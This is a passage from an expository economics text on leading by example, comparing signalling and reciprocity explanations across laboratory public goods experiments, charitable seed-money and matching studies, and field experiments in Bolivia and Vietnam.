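Leaders were right to expect a response. Followers gave 80.6% of the time when the leader gave and only 7.8% of the time when she kept her money. A gift raised the follower's chance of giving by almost 73 percentage points, far more than the one-third increase a leader needs to break even at a return of 0.75. Giving at that return cost her 10 pence, and the follower's response earned her about 22 pence on average.

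Followers also earned slightly more by copying a gift, an average of 91.0 pence compared with 85.9 pence if they did not, which was close to the predicted gain of 5 pence. They gained much more by copying a refusal. If the leader kept her money, a follower earned 40 pence by keeping his own and 12.9 pence by giving.

Players earned 91% of the maximum possible earnings in the sequential treatment and 78% in the simultaneous treatment. The theoretical predictions were 100% and 72%. Earnings in the sequential sessions fell short mainly because followers sometimes kept their money after leaders gave to worthwhile projects. Earnings in the simultaneous sessions were higher than predicted because followers gave about a third of the time without any information. On average, each of those gifts reduced the follower's earnings by 10 pence and raised the leader's by 30 pence.

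Players behaved this way from the first round, when 75% of leaders with a return of 0.75 gave and 69% of followers who saw a gift copied it. People in earlier signalling experiments had often needed many rounds to learn to do so. Potters and colleagues cite one in which an established firm sets its price to deter a rival from entering its market, and players at first ignored what their choices revealed.

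The data don't support the idea that leaders learned quickly because those with a return of 1.5 gave anyway and then saw followers copy them. Leaders facing a return of 0.75 for the first time gave 62.5% of the time if they had already seen a follower copy a gift, and 75% of the time if they had not.

The gap also widened with practice. Scaled up to a full session, contributions in the simultaneous treatment fell from 85.5 units in the first nine rounds to 68 in the last nine, while contributions in the sequential treatment rose slightly, from 115.5 to 119. Giving usually declines as people learn to free ride, as it did in the games that Ledyard and Menietti's group described, so the lack of decline in the sequential treatment is good evidence that followers copied the leader because it was profitable.

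### When both knew

Under full information, showing followers the leader's choice did not raise contributions. Players gave 80.75 units per session in sequential play and 86.50 in simultaneous play, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the last nine rounds, contributions were almost equal, at 75.5 and 73.5 units.

Hardly anyone gave at 0 and nearly everyone gave at 1.5, so reciprocity could matter only at 0.75. There, followers copied a third of the leaders' gifts, although they knew that copying would cost them 10 pence, and they never gave after a refusal. These followers had nothing to learn from the leader's choice, so they must have been either returning a kindness or avoiding coming out ahead of the leader.

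Yet because followers copied one gift in three, a leader earned the same on average whether she gave or kept. With no financial reason to lead, leaders gave at 0.75 only 27% of the time, and followers who saw a leader refuse also refused. Followers gave at 0.75 only 9% of the time in sequential play, compared with 27% in simultaneous play, where some gave without knowing what the leader had done. Conditional kindness therefore lowered the followers' giving, because most leaders did not give.

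Reciprocity might have a stronger effect at other returns. Potters and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton in which both players knew that the return was 0.8. Followers gave 37% of the time after a gift and 3% of the time after a refusal. At that return, a leader gains by giving if it raises the follower's rate of giving by more than 25 points. The difference was 34 points, so leading would have paid even though it revealed nothing about the return. But only 32% of leaders gave.

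Potters and colleagues conclude that signalling explains most of the effect of leading by example in their game. Letting the follower see the leader's choice added 40.5 units per session when only the leader knew the return, and subtracted 5.75 when both players knew it. With four sessions in each treatment, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of reciprocity under full information, but not one as large as 40 units.

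Some followers may still have acted from both motives. Copying a gift cost a follower 10 pence when he knew the return was 0.75, but earned him about 5 pence on average when he didn't know the return. A sense of obligation too weak to make him pay 10 pence might still have led him to copy when the gamble was slightly in his favour. The experiment can't show how many of the copied gifts were partly due to obligation.

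### Did ignorance pay?

The theory also predicts that players earn more when only the leader knows the return than when both know it. In sequential play, a leader and an uninformed follower should together have earned £26.40, compared with £23.80 under full information. In the experiment, contributions were 45% higher when the follower was uninformed than in the sequential full-information treatment, but joint earnings were almost the same, at £24.01 and £23.72. Joint earnings in the simultaneous full-information treatment were £24.00.

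Hiding the return from followers did little to raise earnings because it reduced giving to the best projects. Followers who knew that the return was 1.5 gave 97% of the time, while those who had to infer it from the leader's gift gave only 76% of the time. A gift adds 80 pence to the pair's earnings at 1.5 but only 20 at 0.75. In a typical session, hiding the return led to about 40 more gifts at 0.75, worth roughly £8, but followers made about seven fewer at 1.5, which cost roughly £6. Players also lost a little by giving to worthless projects. The experiment therefore supports Weber's advice, that leaders should keep some information to themselves, as a way to raise contributions, but much less as a way to make people better off.

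Followers' caution also weakens the case for secrecy. In theory, a leader with a return of 1.5 has no reason to prove it, because the follower copies her anyway. In the laboratory, proof would have raised the follower's chance of giving from 76% to 97%, earning the leader about 13 pence more. Leaders with the best projects would therefore have had a reason to show the return if they could, and followers could have concluded that a gift without proof came from a project with a return of 0.75.

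### How favourable the test was

Potters and colleagues offer three reasons why people followed the theory so closely. The game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium gives the pair the highest possible total, and it gives both players the same earnings, so nobody has to choose between being selfish, being useful and being fair. Having one equilibrium isn't enough, since people in some other experiments with a single equilibrium moved towards it only slowly. Potters and colleagues contrast their game with that of Meidinger and Villeval, which has several equilibria, none of which is efficient or gives equal earnings.

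The Nottingham followers knew the possible returns, that the leader had exact information, and that the project was worth as much to her as to them. Leaders outside the laboratory rarely have followers who know all this, and followers who doubted any of it would have had less reason to copy. The stakes were also small, since a follower who ignored a gift lost only about 5 pence on average. With larger sums, followers might think harder about what a gift means or be more reluctant to risk money on an inference.

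Komai, Grossman and Deters (2011), in *Leadership and information in a single‐shot collective action game*, tested the idea in a different game, which people played only once and in which they had to overcome both free riding and the difficulty of coordinating. They also found that when informed people would do best to free ride, giving the information only to leaders raised cooperation more than giving it to everyone.

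The evidence on group size supports the theory less well. In another experiment, Komai and Philip Grossman found that leaders with private information gradually lost their influence as the groups grew. The Nottingham experiment couldn't have shown this, because every leader had only one follower.

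## Experiments in which copying is not clearly signalling

At Nottingham, showing followers the leader's choice made no difference when everyone knew the return, so reciprocity could not be the main reason for copying. In an experiment from the same years, *Leadership in Teams* (2002), Meidinger and Villeval concluded instead that a leader's visible effort influenced followers more through reciprocity than through signalling. They tested both devices in Hermalin's theory with a leader who knew more than her follower. In one version the follower saw how hard the leader worked, and in the other the leader could give up part of her earnings.

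### Effort that followers repay

The structure of the game probably accounts for some of the disagreement. The Nottingham game had a single equilibrium, while Meidinger and Villeval's had several, all with unequal earnings. When there are several equilibria, the follower can't interpret the leader's effort without knowing which one the leader has in mind. A follower who is only reciprocating the leader's effort doesn't need to work this out.

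Unequal earnings also give a follower a reason to respond to the leader's effort that has nothing to do with information. In the team of three from Hermalin's model, a leader whose project is worth 3 earns 2, while each follower earns 3.5. A follower who dislikes earning so much more than the leader will work harder than the project's value alone would justify. Under signalling, he would work half as hard as she does. If he matches her effort, he may be reciprocating, or he may be following a rule of copying the boss.

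The result on sacrifice gives signalling more support. In *Leadership in Teams*, giving up earnings worked as a truthful signal when the follower got none of the money, but failed when the money went to him. In theory, the follower should learn the same thing in both cases, because the leader gives up the same sum and that loss is what makes her signal truthful.

Gratitude could explain the difference. In the team of three, a leader whose project is worth 1.5 should sacrifice 0.25, which leaves her with 0.375. If she sacrifices 1, as a leader with a project worth 3 would, her followers work twice as hard as they should, but she ends up with 0.125. If the money goes to the followers, though, they may feel they owe her something. She does better by faking if gratitude for the larger gift draws over a quarter of a unit more effort from each of them than gratitude for the smaller one. Followers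 don't feel indebted for money she throws away, so that sacrifice still deters her from faking. This is a conjecture about why the transfer failed, but it fits the conclusion that followers repaid visible effort.

### Copying when there is nothing to learn

In most experiments on leading by example, the leader knows no more about the project than anyone else. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's *Leading-by-Example* pools the data from 14 of these experiments, covering 369 groups. Groups of three to six members stayed together for ten to twenty rounds. A randomly chosen member contributed first, and the others saw the amount before choosing their own contributions.

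Groups with a leader contributed more than groups without one, and the difference persisted over the rounds. Followers only partly matched the leader's contribution, so leaders earned less than their followers, which researchers call the leader's curse. Leaders had no private information about the project's value, so signalling cannot explain these results.

The full-information sessions at Nottingham showed no such gain. One likely reason for the difference is that these groups stayed together for ten rounds. A leader could therefore benefit from setting a good example early, and her followers could benefit from keeping her willing to contribute. The Nottingham players changed partners, so they had much less reason to do either.

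Eisenkopf and Kölpin explain the copying with the same dislike of unequal payoffs that the Nottingham team considered. Members who feel this way will contribute if they expect few others to free ride, and a leader who has already given is one fewer possible free rider. Eisenkopf and Kölpin add that her gift may also make followers more optimistic about how many cooperative people the group contains. Followers would then be learning about each other from her example. An experimenter who finds that followers' expectations rise after a gift therefore still has to ask whether those expectations concern the group or the project's value.

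In Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007), group members had different amounts of money to give, and in some groups they did not know how much the others had. Leaders raised contributions when members knew this, but had almost no effect when they didn't. A follower who doesn't know the leader's means can't tell whether a gift of ten units is generous or is a rich member giving little, so he doesn't know what he ought to match. At Nottingham, by contrast, ignorance of the project's value made the leader's example more effective.

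### Letting the informed player go first

In all these games the experimenter set the order of moves, but Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005), in *After you*, let the players choose it. Forty-eight Nottingham students played the three-value game. Before each round, the two partners voted on whether the follower would see the leader's choice, which required both to agree. They voted before the leader learned the return, so her vote could not reveal anything about the project.

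In theory, two outcomes are stable. Both players can vote to let the follower see the leader's choice, or both can vote against it, since a single vote in favour changes nothing. In practice, both voted in favour in 81% of the 432 pairings, and in every other pairing one player voted in favour and the other against. Followers voted in favour 99% of the time and leaders 82% of the time.

The followers' eagerness to see what their leaders had done fits signalling, but followers who wanted to repay kindness, or to give nothing to an unkind leader, would also want to see it. The leaders' choices are better evidence of whether they expected a response. At 0.75, leaders gave 80% of the time when the follower could see their choice and 7% when he couldn't. Followers copied 85% of the gifts they saw and gave after only 4% of refusals, and both players earned about 30% more than in pairs that failed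 to agree.

Potters and colleagues compare these sessions with others in which the experimenters fixed the order of play. The copying rates in the fixed-order sessions match those in the 2007 paper to the decimal, so they are evidently the same sessions. Only the voting treatment is new evidence.

Eleven of the 24 leaders voted at least once in the last nine rounds to hide their choice, which cost them money. Followers had copied 79% of these leaders' gifts in the earlier rounds, compared with 87% for the other leaders, so being copied slightly less often may have discouraged them from showing their choice.

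The behaviour of the pairs that failed to agree is hard to explain by information alone. Leaders in those pairs gave only 69% of the time at a return of 1.5, where giving is profitable whatever the follower does, compared with 98% when the experimenters imposed hidden choices. Three of the eleven leaders never gave when their choice was hidden, which meant losing 20 pence to deny a partner 60.

The experimenters suspect that these were the leaders who had fared worst. A dislike of falling behind would have the same effect, since a leader who gives alone at 1.5 earns 60 pence while her partner earns 100. Followers also gave less often in these pairs, 22% of the time compared with 33% when hidden choices were imposed, perhaps because they cared less about a partner who had refused to be seen. If feelings about a partner could make some players turn down a guaranteed profit, those feelings may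 well have contributed to the copying too. Potters and colleagues also mention an experiment by Kumru and Vesterlund in which concern for status led followers to copy.

### Words in place of the act

If followers copy because of what they have learned, they should respond the same way to any other source of the same information. *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2013) comes close to testing this. Students at Tilburg University played the three-value game with new partners each round. The payoffs differed only in that a unit given now earned the partner twice what it earned the giver. When the value was 0.75, both players earned 90 points if both gave and 40 if both kept, while a lone giver earned 30 and her partner 100.

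In one treatment the follower saw the leader's choice, and in another he saw nothing. In two other treatments he saw only a message, in which the leader either named one of the three returns or said whether she was contributing. She could lie at no cost.

Cheap talk can work in this game because the worst project returns exactly zero, so a leader who sees that return has no reason to lie. A leader who sees 0.75 gains if the follower gives his unit, so she should claim 1.5. In theory, then, the follower learns the same thing from a claim of 1.5 as from a visible gift, that the return is either 0.75 or 1.5, and he should respond equally to both. With cheap talk, though, the leader who sees 0.75 keeps her own unit.

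Leaders mostly behaved this way. In the second half of the experiment, those with a return of 0.75 claimed it was 1.5 in 75% of cases and told the truth in 21%. The table shows how followers responded, alongside the average return a follower could have expected if he had known how leaders behaved.

| What the follower saw | Average return | Followers who gave |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.75 | 39% |
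| **"I contribute"** | 1.05 | 53% |
| **"The return is high"** | 1.07 | 61% |
| **The leader's gift** | 1.10 | 88% |

The last three rows give almost the same information about the project's value, and in each of them a follower who cared only about his own earnings should have given. Followers nevertheless responded much more strongly to the gift than to the words. They may have trusted the leaders less than the leaders' actual honesty deserved. Part of the response to a gift may instead have been repayment, which cost followers little in this game relative to what the leader received. At 0.75, copying cost the follower 10 points and brought the leader 60. At Nottingham, the same sacrifice brought the leader 30 pence. The experiment can't rule out either explanation, because the averages are based on what leaders did and followers may have believed something else.

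Serra-Garcia and colleagues confirmed the Nottingham result for leaders with new players in another country. When the return was 0.75, leaders gave 81% of the time if the follower could see them and 13% if not. But the experiment had no treatment in which the follower knew the return, so it could not measure how much followers copy when they have nothing to learn from the leader.

The wording affected the leaders more than it affected what followers could infer. When the return was 0.75, leaders who had to talk about their own contribution contributed 33% of the time, against 14% for those who talked about the return. In an extra treatment, leaders reported their choice afterwards ("I have contributed"), and contributions fell again, with leaders keeping their unit 83% of the time. The experimenters conclude that "I contribute" felt like a promise. Followers still learned no more about the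 project from it, because leaders with returns of 0.75 and 1.5 both said it most of the time.

### Words beside the act

*Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) reports an earlier experiment by the same team that kept the visible gift and added a message about the return. It used the same payoffs and three treatments with 32 students each. The leader sent no message in the first treatment and had to name a single return in the second. In the third she could also be vague ("0.75 or 1.5") or send a blank message.

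The messages had no significant effect on contributions or joint earnings, but they let an observer compare gifts that would otherwise have looked alike. When leaders had to name one return, those with a return of 0.75 admitted it in only 28% of cases. Followers copied 84% of the gifts that came with a claim of 1.5, and 33% of those that came with an admission of 0.75. The 33% rate is almost exactly the same as the rate at Nottingham when both players knew the return was 0.75.

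This is good evidence that followers were responding to information. A leader who gives while admitting that the return is 0.75 is more generous than one who gives while claiming it is 1.5, because her gift alone loses her money. Reciprocity would lead followers to copy her more often, but they copied her less than half as often. However, there were only about 27 such admissions, in four groups of eight players, and the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

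In the treatment with vague messages, followers copied most gifts even when leaders had in effect told them that copying would lose money. They copied 74% of the gifts that came with an admission of 0.75 and 87% of those with a claim of 1.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Given what leaders did, the average return behind the admissions was 0.84, so copying those gifts did lose money.

Serra-Garcia and colleagues suggest that when there were eight messages to choose from, followers stopped attending to them and went by what the leader did. Followers might also have copied the leader to return the leader's kindness, but then copying should have risen in the treatment with three messages too. Followers responded very differently to the same gift and the same words in the two treatments, and neither signalling nor reciprocity explains this without a further assumption about attention.

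Followers also failed to draw conclusions from silence. When vague messages were available, leaders with a return of 1.5 sent a precise and true message with their gift in 76% of cases. A blank message was therefore a bad sign, and nearly two-thirds of the gifts sent with one were made when the project returned only 0.75. Followers still copied 79% of the gifts that came with a blank message. Sobel's unravelling argument requires followers to be more suspicious of silence than these were.

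### What a test needs to separate the two explanations

No independent team appears to have replicated the Nottingham comparison of informed and uninformed followers as of 2026. The closest later work, at Tilburg, shares an author with it and left out the informed followers. A test that could tell signalling from reciprocity would need most of the following:

- All four of the Nottingham treatments, including the two with informed followers. Without those two, a rise in contributions fits both explanations.
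- At least one return, like 0.75 at Nottingham, at which an informed follower would keep his unit although the pair would do better if both gave.
- New, anonymous partners in each round. In fixed groups, copying can be an investment in the leader's future behaviour.
- A leader who moves first but knows no more than her follower. Telling the follower the return removes the signal, but it also turns a favourable gamble into a certain loss at 0.75. A gift from an ignorant leader carries no news about the project and leaves him just as uncertain. If the average return were slightly below 1, even a mild sense of obligation would show up as copying.
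- A computer that gives whenever an informed leader would. Its gifts carry the same news as hers, and the follower has nobody to thank.
- Payments to followers for estimating the return accurately after they see the leader's move. At Tilburg, such estimates could have shown whether followers distrusted the messages or believed them and still felt less obliged to give.
- A change in the payoffs that alters what a gift means without making it less kind. With a best return of 1.2 in place of 1.5, a follower who reads gifts correctly should copy only about one in three. Giving at 0.75 costs the leader as much as before and benefits him as much, so a follower who copies out of gratitude has no reason to do so less often.

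## Early gifts to charities and village projects

Fundraisers usually begin a large campaign by privately asking a wealthy person for a big gift, which they announce when they turn to everyone else. *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni, 2006) quotes a standard handbook that recommends a first gift of at least a tenth of the campaign's goal. Universities even press donors who would rather stay anonymous to let them publicize the gift. Economists found this hard to explain, because the standard theory of giving predicts that announcing a gift won't raise more money and may raise less.

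### Why an early gift should put others off

In the laboratory games, each unit given returned the same amount no matter how much the players had already given. But at most charities the first thousand pounds does more good than the tenth thousand, so a donor who learns that someone else has given has less reason to give. Economists call the resulting drop in giving crowding out.

Suppose two donors have 90 each, and each one's satisfaction is the square root of the money they keep plus the square root of the charity's total. Each does best by giving until the money they have left equals that total, so if one gives 2 more, the other does best to give 1 less. If neither can see the other's gift, both give 30 and the charity gets 60.

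If the first donor instead gives in public and can give only once, she gives nothing and keeps her whole 90. The second donor sees that the charity has no money and gives 45, so the charity's total falls from 60 to 45. The economist Hal Varian showed in 1994 that announcing the first gift reduces the total in this way.

Vesterlund (2002; final version 2003) objects in *The informational value of sequential fundraising* that no fundraiser would refuse a second gift from the same donor. If the first donor can give again, the second expects her to, so he gives 30 and she then adds 30. The total is again 60, so the fundraiser has no reason to announce the first gift or to hide it.

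Fundraisers clearly care whether gifts are announced, and Vesterlund cites a 1984 study of a telethon that supports announcing them. The broadcast raised $771 an hour when presenters read out donors' names and amounts, and $412 when they did not, though she treats the figures with caution because the presenters often departed from the planned schedule. Donors' enjoyment of publicity would not seem to explain the practice, because a charity could publicize gifts after the campaign had ended and would have no need to persuade modest donors to go public.

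### Paying to find out

Vesterlund's explanation is that donors don't know which charities are any good. In her model, a charity is equally likely to be good or worthless, and the fundraiser knows which. The first donor can pay to find out. The second donor sees her gift, if the fundraiser announces it, but he doesn't see whether she did any research. With the two donors from the example, the charity receives these amounts:

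| | Good charity | Worthless charity |
|---|---|---|
| **Both donors know the quality** | 60 | 0 |
| **Nobody does the research** | 20 | 20 |
| **First donor does the research, and the charity announces her gift** | 64 | 0 |
| **First donor does the research, and the charity keeps her gift secret** | just under 45 | 0 |

The 64 comes from a first gift of about 39 and a second of about 26. If both donors knew that the charity was good, the first would give only 30. But a gift of 30 would not convince the second donor if he didn't know, because the first donor might be bluffing. Without doing the research she would normally give 10, but she would rather give 30 if that made him think she had checked. Bluffing stops being worthwhile at about 39, so an informed first donor has to give that much to convince him.

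Crowding out alone would stop the second donor from giving anything after her gift of 39. If he thought the odds were even that the charity was good, he would add nothing once it had more than 22.5. But he learns from her gift that the charity is good, and he then wants to give 26. The information outweighs the crowding out only if she has done the research. In this example she will pay up to about 17 for it, or 19% of her income. If it costs more, nobody checks, and the charity gets 20 whether or not it announces the first gift. She would be willing to pay less if donors were already fairly sure that the charity was good.

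A good charity therefore wants its first gift announced, and it raises more than it would if everyone knew its quality. The first donor gives about 9 more than in that case, and the second reduces his gift by only half that amount. As in Hermalin's team, the leader bears the cost of the gain. A worthless charity can't hide its quality by refusing to announce the first gift, because donors would infer from the refusal that it is worthless.

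Vesterlund's result has two weak points. If research costs less than about 5% of the first donor's income, a second equilibrium exists in which good charities keep the first gift secret. The first donor still researches the charity, and the second relies on her and gives nothing. Vesterlund thinks this equilibrium is less likely, since good charities raise more by announcing the gift, but the theory doesn't rule it out. The result also depends on the first donor being free to give again. Vesterlund notes that when an informed leader can commit to a single gift, the charity often does better not to announce it.

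### Why the first donor is rich

In Vesterlund's model, a bad charity is worthless, so a donor who finds one has no reason to lie about it. Andreoni adds a middle grade, a charity worth supporting modestly. A leader who finds one would like the other donors to think it excellent, so they discount an ordinary gift.

Suppose the modest charity is worth half as much to the same two donors as the excellent one, and ignore the cost of research. A leader who is honest about a modest charity gives 10, but she would rather give 30 if that convinced the other donor it was excellent. So a leader who has found an excellent charity again has to give about 39 to be believed. Whichever donor leads has to cut her own spending to about 51, so a leader with 95 would give 44 and one with 85 would give 34. The charity would receive 64 in total either way.

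Nobody wants to be the leader, since she pays for the research and then gives more than she would like. Andreoni models the choice of leader as a waiting game. The research costs everyone the same sum, and the richest person misses it least. As time passes, there are fewer years left to enjoy the new building or park, and eventually only the richest person would still be willing to act. The others foresee this and leave it to her, so she gains nothing by waiting and gives at the start. If people don't know each other's research costs, the richest few will wait to see who gives first. Andreoni suggests that fundraisers can shorten the delay by bringing these people together, which would explain why several lead donors often give as a group.

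He also asks whether the rich donor could save money by paying for everyone else's research. The others might refuse, because their ignorance forces her to give so much.

The prediction of an unusually large first gift is open to doubt, because the leader might instead give a moderate sum that shows only that the charity is worth supporting, as a gift did in the Nottingham game. Andreoni rules this out by arguing that she could not resist giving again if the charity were excellent, so followers would read the lack of a second gift as bad news. Large first gifts from rich people would also be expected if donors wanted praise. He shows that adding this motive makes the richest person even more likely to lead, so the pattern alone can't be used to distinguish signaling from a desire for praise.

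### Seed money and a famous name

In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested announced gifts in a real campaign. In late 1999 they wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida with incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity. The letters asked for help in buying $3,000 computers for a new environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. Each letter gave the share of the price that the centre had already raised, which fundraisers call seed money. The share was 10%, 33% or 67%, with 1,000 households randomly assigned to each level.

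| | 10% seed | 33% seed | 67% seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Households that gave** | 37 | 64 | 82 |
| **Average gift** | $16 | $26 | $40 |
| **Total given** | $581 | $1,668 | $3,260 |

More seed money brought in more donors and larger gifts, the opposite of what crowding out predicts. But raising the seed money from 10% to 67% took $1,700 more per computer and brought in only about $1,340 more from the public.

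List and Lucking-Reiley were testing a different theory, also by Andreoni, in which people hold back for fear that a campaign will miss its target and waste their money. Seed money reduces that fear by bringing the target closer. However, half of the letters at each level promised a refund if the campaign failed, which should have removed the fear. Seed money worked about as well in those letters as in the others, which is good evidence that it also worked for some other reason.

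Seed money could have been a sign of the centre's quality, and List and Lucking-Reiley find this explanation promising. But the letters did not name the earlier donors. Vesterlund's argument requires followers to know who gave as well as how much, since they can't learn a project's worth from a gift by someone who never looked into it. Households could also have taken the seed as a guide to how much to give, although a smaller remaining target might equally have led them to think they owed less. Every change in the seed changed all of these things at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

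*How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* reports a later pair of experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of the donor's knowledge. A charity sent letters promising to match gifts with money from a large donor. The letters differed only in whether they named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as that donor or left it anonymous. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, naming the foundation raised 51% more per letter from people who had not given to the charity before.

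The effect continued after the matching offer ended, and it was largest among people who had given to other charities that work on poverty. A separate survey found that people who give to such charities know the foundation better. The researchers conclude that the foundation's name worked mainly as a sign of quality. Their evidence supports this, since people who knew the foundation's work had the most reason to trust its judgement. But those people might also have been the most eager to be associated with it, in which case a desire for status would produce the same pattern.

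### Elected leaders in Bolivia

In Jack and Recalde (2015), *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, the followers already knew their leaders. The study involved 580 people in 52 rural Bolivian communities. Participants earned 35 bolivianos (about $5) for completing a survey and could then give any of it towards environmental education books for the local school, which cost 10 bolivianos each. In some sessions everyone gave in private. In others, either the community's elected president or a randomly chosen member announced a gift first, and the rest then gave in private.

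Sessions in which the president led raised about 9 bolivianos more than private sessions, an increase of roughly 20%, but the estimate is imprecise (standard error 5). Sessions with a randomly chosen leader raised no more than private ones.

Most of the increase came from the presidents. They gave 14.3 bolivianos on average when they led, while both their followers and people giving in private averaged 7.8. Followers responded in both directions. Compared with people in private sessions, they were 18 percentage points less likely to give at least 10 bolivianos if the president gave less than 10, and 15 points more likely if the president gave 10 or more. The presidents chose their own gifts, so some of this match may reflect a mood they shared with the others in the room.

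The experiment partly tested signalling by having half of the participants, always including the leader, look through the books for five minutes before deciding. Followers who had seen the books had less to learn from the leader's gift. Those who had not seen them copied the president's gift more closely, as signalling predicts, but the gifts of those who had seen them still moved towards the president's. Followers of randomly chosen leaders did not fit this pattern.

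Jack and Recalde conclude that signalling was only part of the president's influence. They regard their estimate of that part as a minimum, because followers who had seen the books might still think the president a better judge of them. Followers who had not seen the books also didn't know that the leader had. Seeing the books may have taught people little, since most people in pilot discussions already thought they were good, and inspecting them made no detectable difference to what people gave when nobody led.

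Followers gave in secret, so fear of punishment probably does not explain the leaders' influence, but reciprocity and status might. Randomly chosen leaders who resembled presidents in education, wealth and other traits had as much influence as presidents did. Such people might be more respected, or they might be better judges of schoolbooks.

### Managers in Vietnam

Nguyen and Kim, in *The Ripple Effect of Managerial Behavior*, studied managers and employees from 320 small Vietnamese firms. The managers played a public goods game like the one Ledyard described, in groups of three with 50 points each. Employees later played the same game after seeing a manager's decision. The manager's decision influenced employees more when the experimenters concealed the manager's identity.

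This result doesn't fit well with an explanation based on status or pressure, which would predict that naming the boss makes the example more effective. Nguyen and Kim suggest that employees suspected named managers of trying to look good, and so learned less from the example about how cooperative the manager really was. They developed this model to account for the finding, so the finding can't also serve as a separate test of it. Employees might also have taken an example without a name as the normal way to play.

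Even if Nguyen and Kim are right, the signal is about the manager's character, since everyone knew what a contributed point would return. The experiment therefore can't show whether employees would learn about a project from what their manager gives to it. Managers and employees also kept working together afterwards, which gave employees a reason to cooperate that strangers in a laboratory don't have.

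## When a contribution stops being readable

Employees in the Vietnamese firms may have learned less from a named manager because a named manager had a reason to look good. Any follower can have this difficulty, because to learn from a leader's contribution he has to work out what would have made her hold back. He can do that only if he knows what she wants, what the contribution cost her, and whether her information is relevant to his own return.

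### Leaders who would give anyway

Some leaders give because they enjoy being seen to give, or because their position calls for it. Potters and colleagues did not consider such leaders, but their three-value game, with equally likely returns of 0, 0.75 and 1.5, extends easily to include them. Let λ be the share of leaders who give regardless of the return, and let the rest give only at 0.75 and 1.5, as before.

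Take one round at each return. Leaders give in both of the better rounds and, on average, λ times in the worthless one, which makes 2 + λ gifts. The returns behind those gifts add up to 2.25, because the gifts to the worthless project add nothing. The average return behind a gift is therefore

2.25 / (2 + λ).

When λ, the share of leaders who give regardless of the project's value, is zero, a follower who copies a gift can expect a return of 1.125 per unit contributed, so copying is worthwhile. The expected return falls to 1 when λ is a quarter. Above that, a follower who copies every gift loses money on average.

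Both players would then act partly at random, as they did when the best return was only 1.2. If λ is a third, for example, self-interested leaders give half the time when the return is 0.75, and followers copy one gift in three. Once λ passes 0.4, followers ignore every gift, even though self-interested leaders now give only to the best projects.

Leaders who never give do less harm. Followers already keep their money when a leader refuses to give, and they can still take a gift as a sign that the project returns 1.125 on average. The pair loses, however, the contributions that these leaders would have drawn from followers by giving.

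At Nottingham, leaders almost never gave at a return of 0, so λ was close to zero. They were anonymous and had no praise to gain, which also favoured the theory. The limit of one in four also depends on the best return being only moderately high. If it were 2, copying every gift would be profitable until three leaders in four gave regardless of the return.

One remedy is to make the act more expensive for people who enjoy it. Daido and Murooka (2022), in *The Provision of High-powered Incentives under Multitasking*, consider a salesperson who can sell or spend time on informal activities, such as community events. His company can measure his sales, but only he knows whether an event is good for business or just fun. The company wants to support only the useful events.

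Suppose an employee can either attend an event or try to make a sale, which succeeds half the time. Attending is worth 2 to him if the event is unimportant and 3 if it is important, and company support doubles either figure. If the company knew which events mattered, a bonus of 4 per sale would keep him away from the others, since he would expect to earn 2 by selling. But if the company takes his attendance as a sign that the event matters, it also supports the unimportant events he attends, which makes them worth 4 to him. The bonus then has to be 8. He still goes to the important events, which are worth 6 with support, so the company can again infer from his attendance that an event is important. Daido and Murooka show that the bonus can even exceed what the sale brings in.

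### What followers can see of the cost

A follower who sometimes mistakes a refusal for a gift faces the same problem as one whose leaders have mixed motives. If λ is now the share of refusals the follower mistakes for gifts, the same formula applies, and copying every apparent gift is no longer worthwhile when λ exceeds a quarter.

The follower also has to know that the leader can't take her contribution back. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022), a model of a leader who invests in a new technology before others do, assumes that she can neither withdraw nor invest late, perhaps because reversing herself would ruin her reputation. Without such an assumption, a leader with a return of 0.75 could contribute her unit, wait for the follower to copy her, then withdraw it and end with 1.75. Contributing would cost her no more than making a promise, so followers would have to treat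 it as cheap talk.

Followers can see a leader contribute without knowing how much she gave up. Followers in Hermalin's team overestimate the project if the leader finds the work less tiring than they think, and a hidden subsidy misleads them in the same way. In the earlier case with returns of 0.3, 0.75 and 1.5, a leader with one follower keeps her unit when the return is 0.3. If someone secretly refunds half of whatever she gives, giving costs her only 0.5, so she gives to every project. The follower believes that the average return behind a gift is 1.125, but it is 0.85, so he loses 0.15 on average each time he copies her.

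The refund does less damage if the follower knows about it. In equilibrium he copies two gifts in three, which leaves a leader with a return of 0.3 nothing to gain by giving. That leader gives only a little more than a third of the time, and the average return when a leader gives is 1.

### When her return is not his

In the games so far, a project is worth as much to the follower as to the leader. But a donor may give to a hospital because it treats her own illness, and her gift is then poor evidence of the hospital's value to someone with other concerns.

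Suppose the follower's return sometimes equals the leader's and is otherwise a fresh draw from 0, 0.75 and 1.5. When the leader gives, he can expect a return of 1.125 if his equals hers and 0.75 if it is a fresh draw. Copying her is worthwhile only if his return is a fresh draw at most one time in three. If it is always a fresh draw, he learns nothing from her gift, however expensive and public it is.

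In Hermalin's team of three, the effect is more gradual. Suppose that when the project is worth one unit more to the leader, it is worth only half a unit more to each follower on average. The followers respond less to her effort, so she gains less by working hard. By Zhou's condition, her effort falls from 0.67θ to about 0.54θ. If the values were unrelated, it would fall to 0.33θ, the same as if nobody were watching her.

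The leader must also know something her followers don't already know well enough. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (2023) analyses a game in which the return on investing rises with the number of people who invest, so everyone has to guess what the others will do. Followers who have only vague information of their own imitate a well-informed leader, but followers with precise information may coordinate against her and leave her with a loss. A leader who fears this may not invest even when everyone would gain. The result doesn't carry over directly to public goods, because the model has no free riding. In the give-or-keep game, a follower's best choice doesn't depend on what other followers do, so he doesn't need to guess.

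### Two leaders who disagree

Zhou studied a team of three in which two members know θ and work first, and the third sees both efforts before choosing his own. All three share the output equally. If the leaders' efforts imply the same θ, the follower believes it. In equilibrium they always do, so Bayes' rule doesn't settle what he would believe if they implied different values, but that belief determines how hard the leaders work.

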